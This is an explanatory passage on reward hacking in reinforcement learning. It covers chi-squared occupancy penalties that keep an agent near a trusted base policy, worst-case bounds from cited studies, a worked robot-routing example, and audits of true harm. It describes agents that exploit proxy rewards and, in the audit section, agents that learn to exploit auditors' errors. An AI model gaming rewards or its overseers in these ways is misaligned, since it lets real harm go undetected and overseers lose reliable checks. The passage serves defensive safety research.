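One response to unlisted hazards is to keep the agent close to behaviour people already consider acceptable. Laidlaw and colleagues assume the designer has a base policy that behaves this way, such as a standard model of human driving. They require the proxy reward to correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, but allow the two to differ by any amount elsewhere. They count it as reward hacking if optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy earns.

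Their method subtracts a penalty for departing from the base policy. The penalty depends on the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures,

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)²/μ₀(s, a) − 1,

where μ belongs to the new policy and μ₀ to the base policy. The divergence grows quickly when the agent often does something that the base policy rarely does, and it is infinite if the base policy never does it. Language-model training usually penalises changes in action probabilities instead, but this can miss large changes in behaviour. A robot that makes one unusual turn and then stays in a courtyard all day has changed its action probabilities at only one junction.

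Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose control and language-model training. In all four, penalising changes in occupancy led to a higher true reward than penalising changes in action probabilities. In some settings, it was hard to tune the action penalty to prevent reward hacking while still allowing improvement. The chi-squared version was also less sensitive to the strength of the penalty, which helps when a designer cannot measure true reward and so must choose the strength without seeing its effect.

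Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a worst-case problem over all rewards with a given correlation r to the proxy. If a policy improves the proxy by x standard deviations, they prove that its true reward improves by at least

r x − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − x²)

standard deviations. With r = 0.9 and x = 1, the policy is sure to beat the reference policy only while χ² is below about 5.3. In five environments, their method had better worst-case returns than that of Laidlaw and colleagues. That is partly to be expected, since worst-case return is what it optimises. The guarantee also requires the new policy to avoid anything that the reference policy never does, because the worst case there has no bound.

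These experiments concern rewards, but similar reasoning gives a margin for a cost. Let m be the average harm per trip that the sensor misses under the trusted policy, and σ the standard deviation of that missed harm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average harm missed under a new policy is at most

m + σ √χ².

Suppose the trusted policy takes A on 30 percent of trips, B on 69 percent and C on 1 percent. Then m is 0.06 and σ is about 0.6. For a policy that splits trips evenly between A and C, the bound is just over 3, and the sensor actually misses 3. If the designer requires χ² to be at most 0.25, the robot can take C on at most 6 percent of trips, and the sensor misses at most 0.36. The harm and delay limits of 2 are then infeasible again, which is the correct result.

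The limit also excludes good behaviour that the trusted policy rarely or never shows, so the robot would have to avoid the courtyard even if it were harmless. The limit helps little if the trusted policy itself does too much harm. A softer version, which Grontas and colleagues mention, keeps the occupancy measure within a fixed distance of an expert's. If the sum of absolute differences can be at most 0.1, the robot can use a new route on up to 5 percent of trips. The designer then needs some idea of how harmful a new route could be.

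### Independent audits

An audit measures true harm directly on a sample of trips, for example by sending observers or interviewing people along the route. The designer doesn't have to list the hazards in advance. The audit also measures the cost function's error where it matters, in the places the agent actually goes.

The evidence for audits is less direct than the evidence for staying close to a trusted policy. In the language-model study by Pandit and colleagues, human experts found unsafe answers that the learned cost models had passed. Automatic checks seem a poor substitute for human review, since the detectors that Pan and colleagues tested were unreliable. But neither study tested whether regular audits keep a constrained agent safe over time.

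The number of trips to audit depends on how common the harm is. When the robot takes only A and C, auditing a single trip is enough to reveal the problem, because even the less harmful route has a true harm of 4. If only 1 percent of trips cause unrecorded harm, a random sample of 100 trips has a 37 percent chance of missing them all, and a sample of 300 has a 5 percent chance. For a disaster that occurs on one trip in 1,000, the designer needs to audit about 3,000 trips to reduce the chance of missing it to 5 percent, and by then there would probably have been several disasters.

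The auditors must also use a different source of information than the agent does. If they read the same harm sensor, they will find no harm on route C. And if the designer trains the agent on the audit results, the agent can learn to exploit the auditors' errors as well, so the designer should keep some of the results out of training.

Audits and a limit on departure work better together. The limit reduces harm beforehand but cannot show whether an unfamiliar route is safe, and audits find harm only after it has happened. With C limited to 6 percent of trips, an audit of 100 random trips has a 99.8 percent chance of including the courtyard at least once. If the auditors find harm there, the designer can add it to the cost of C. If they find none over enough trips, the designer can let the robot use the route more often.
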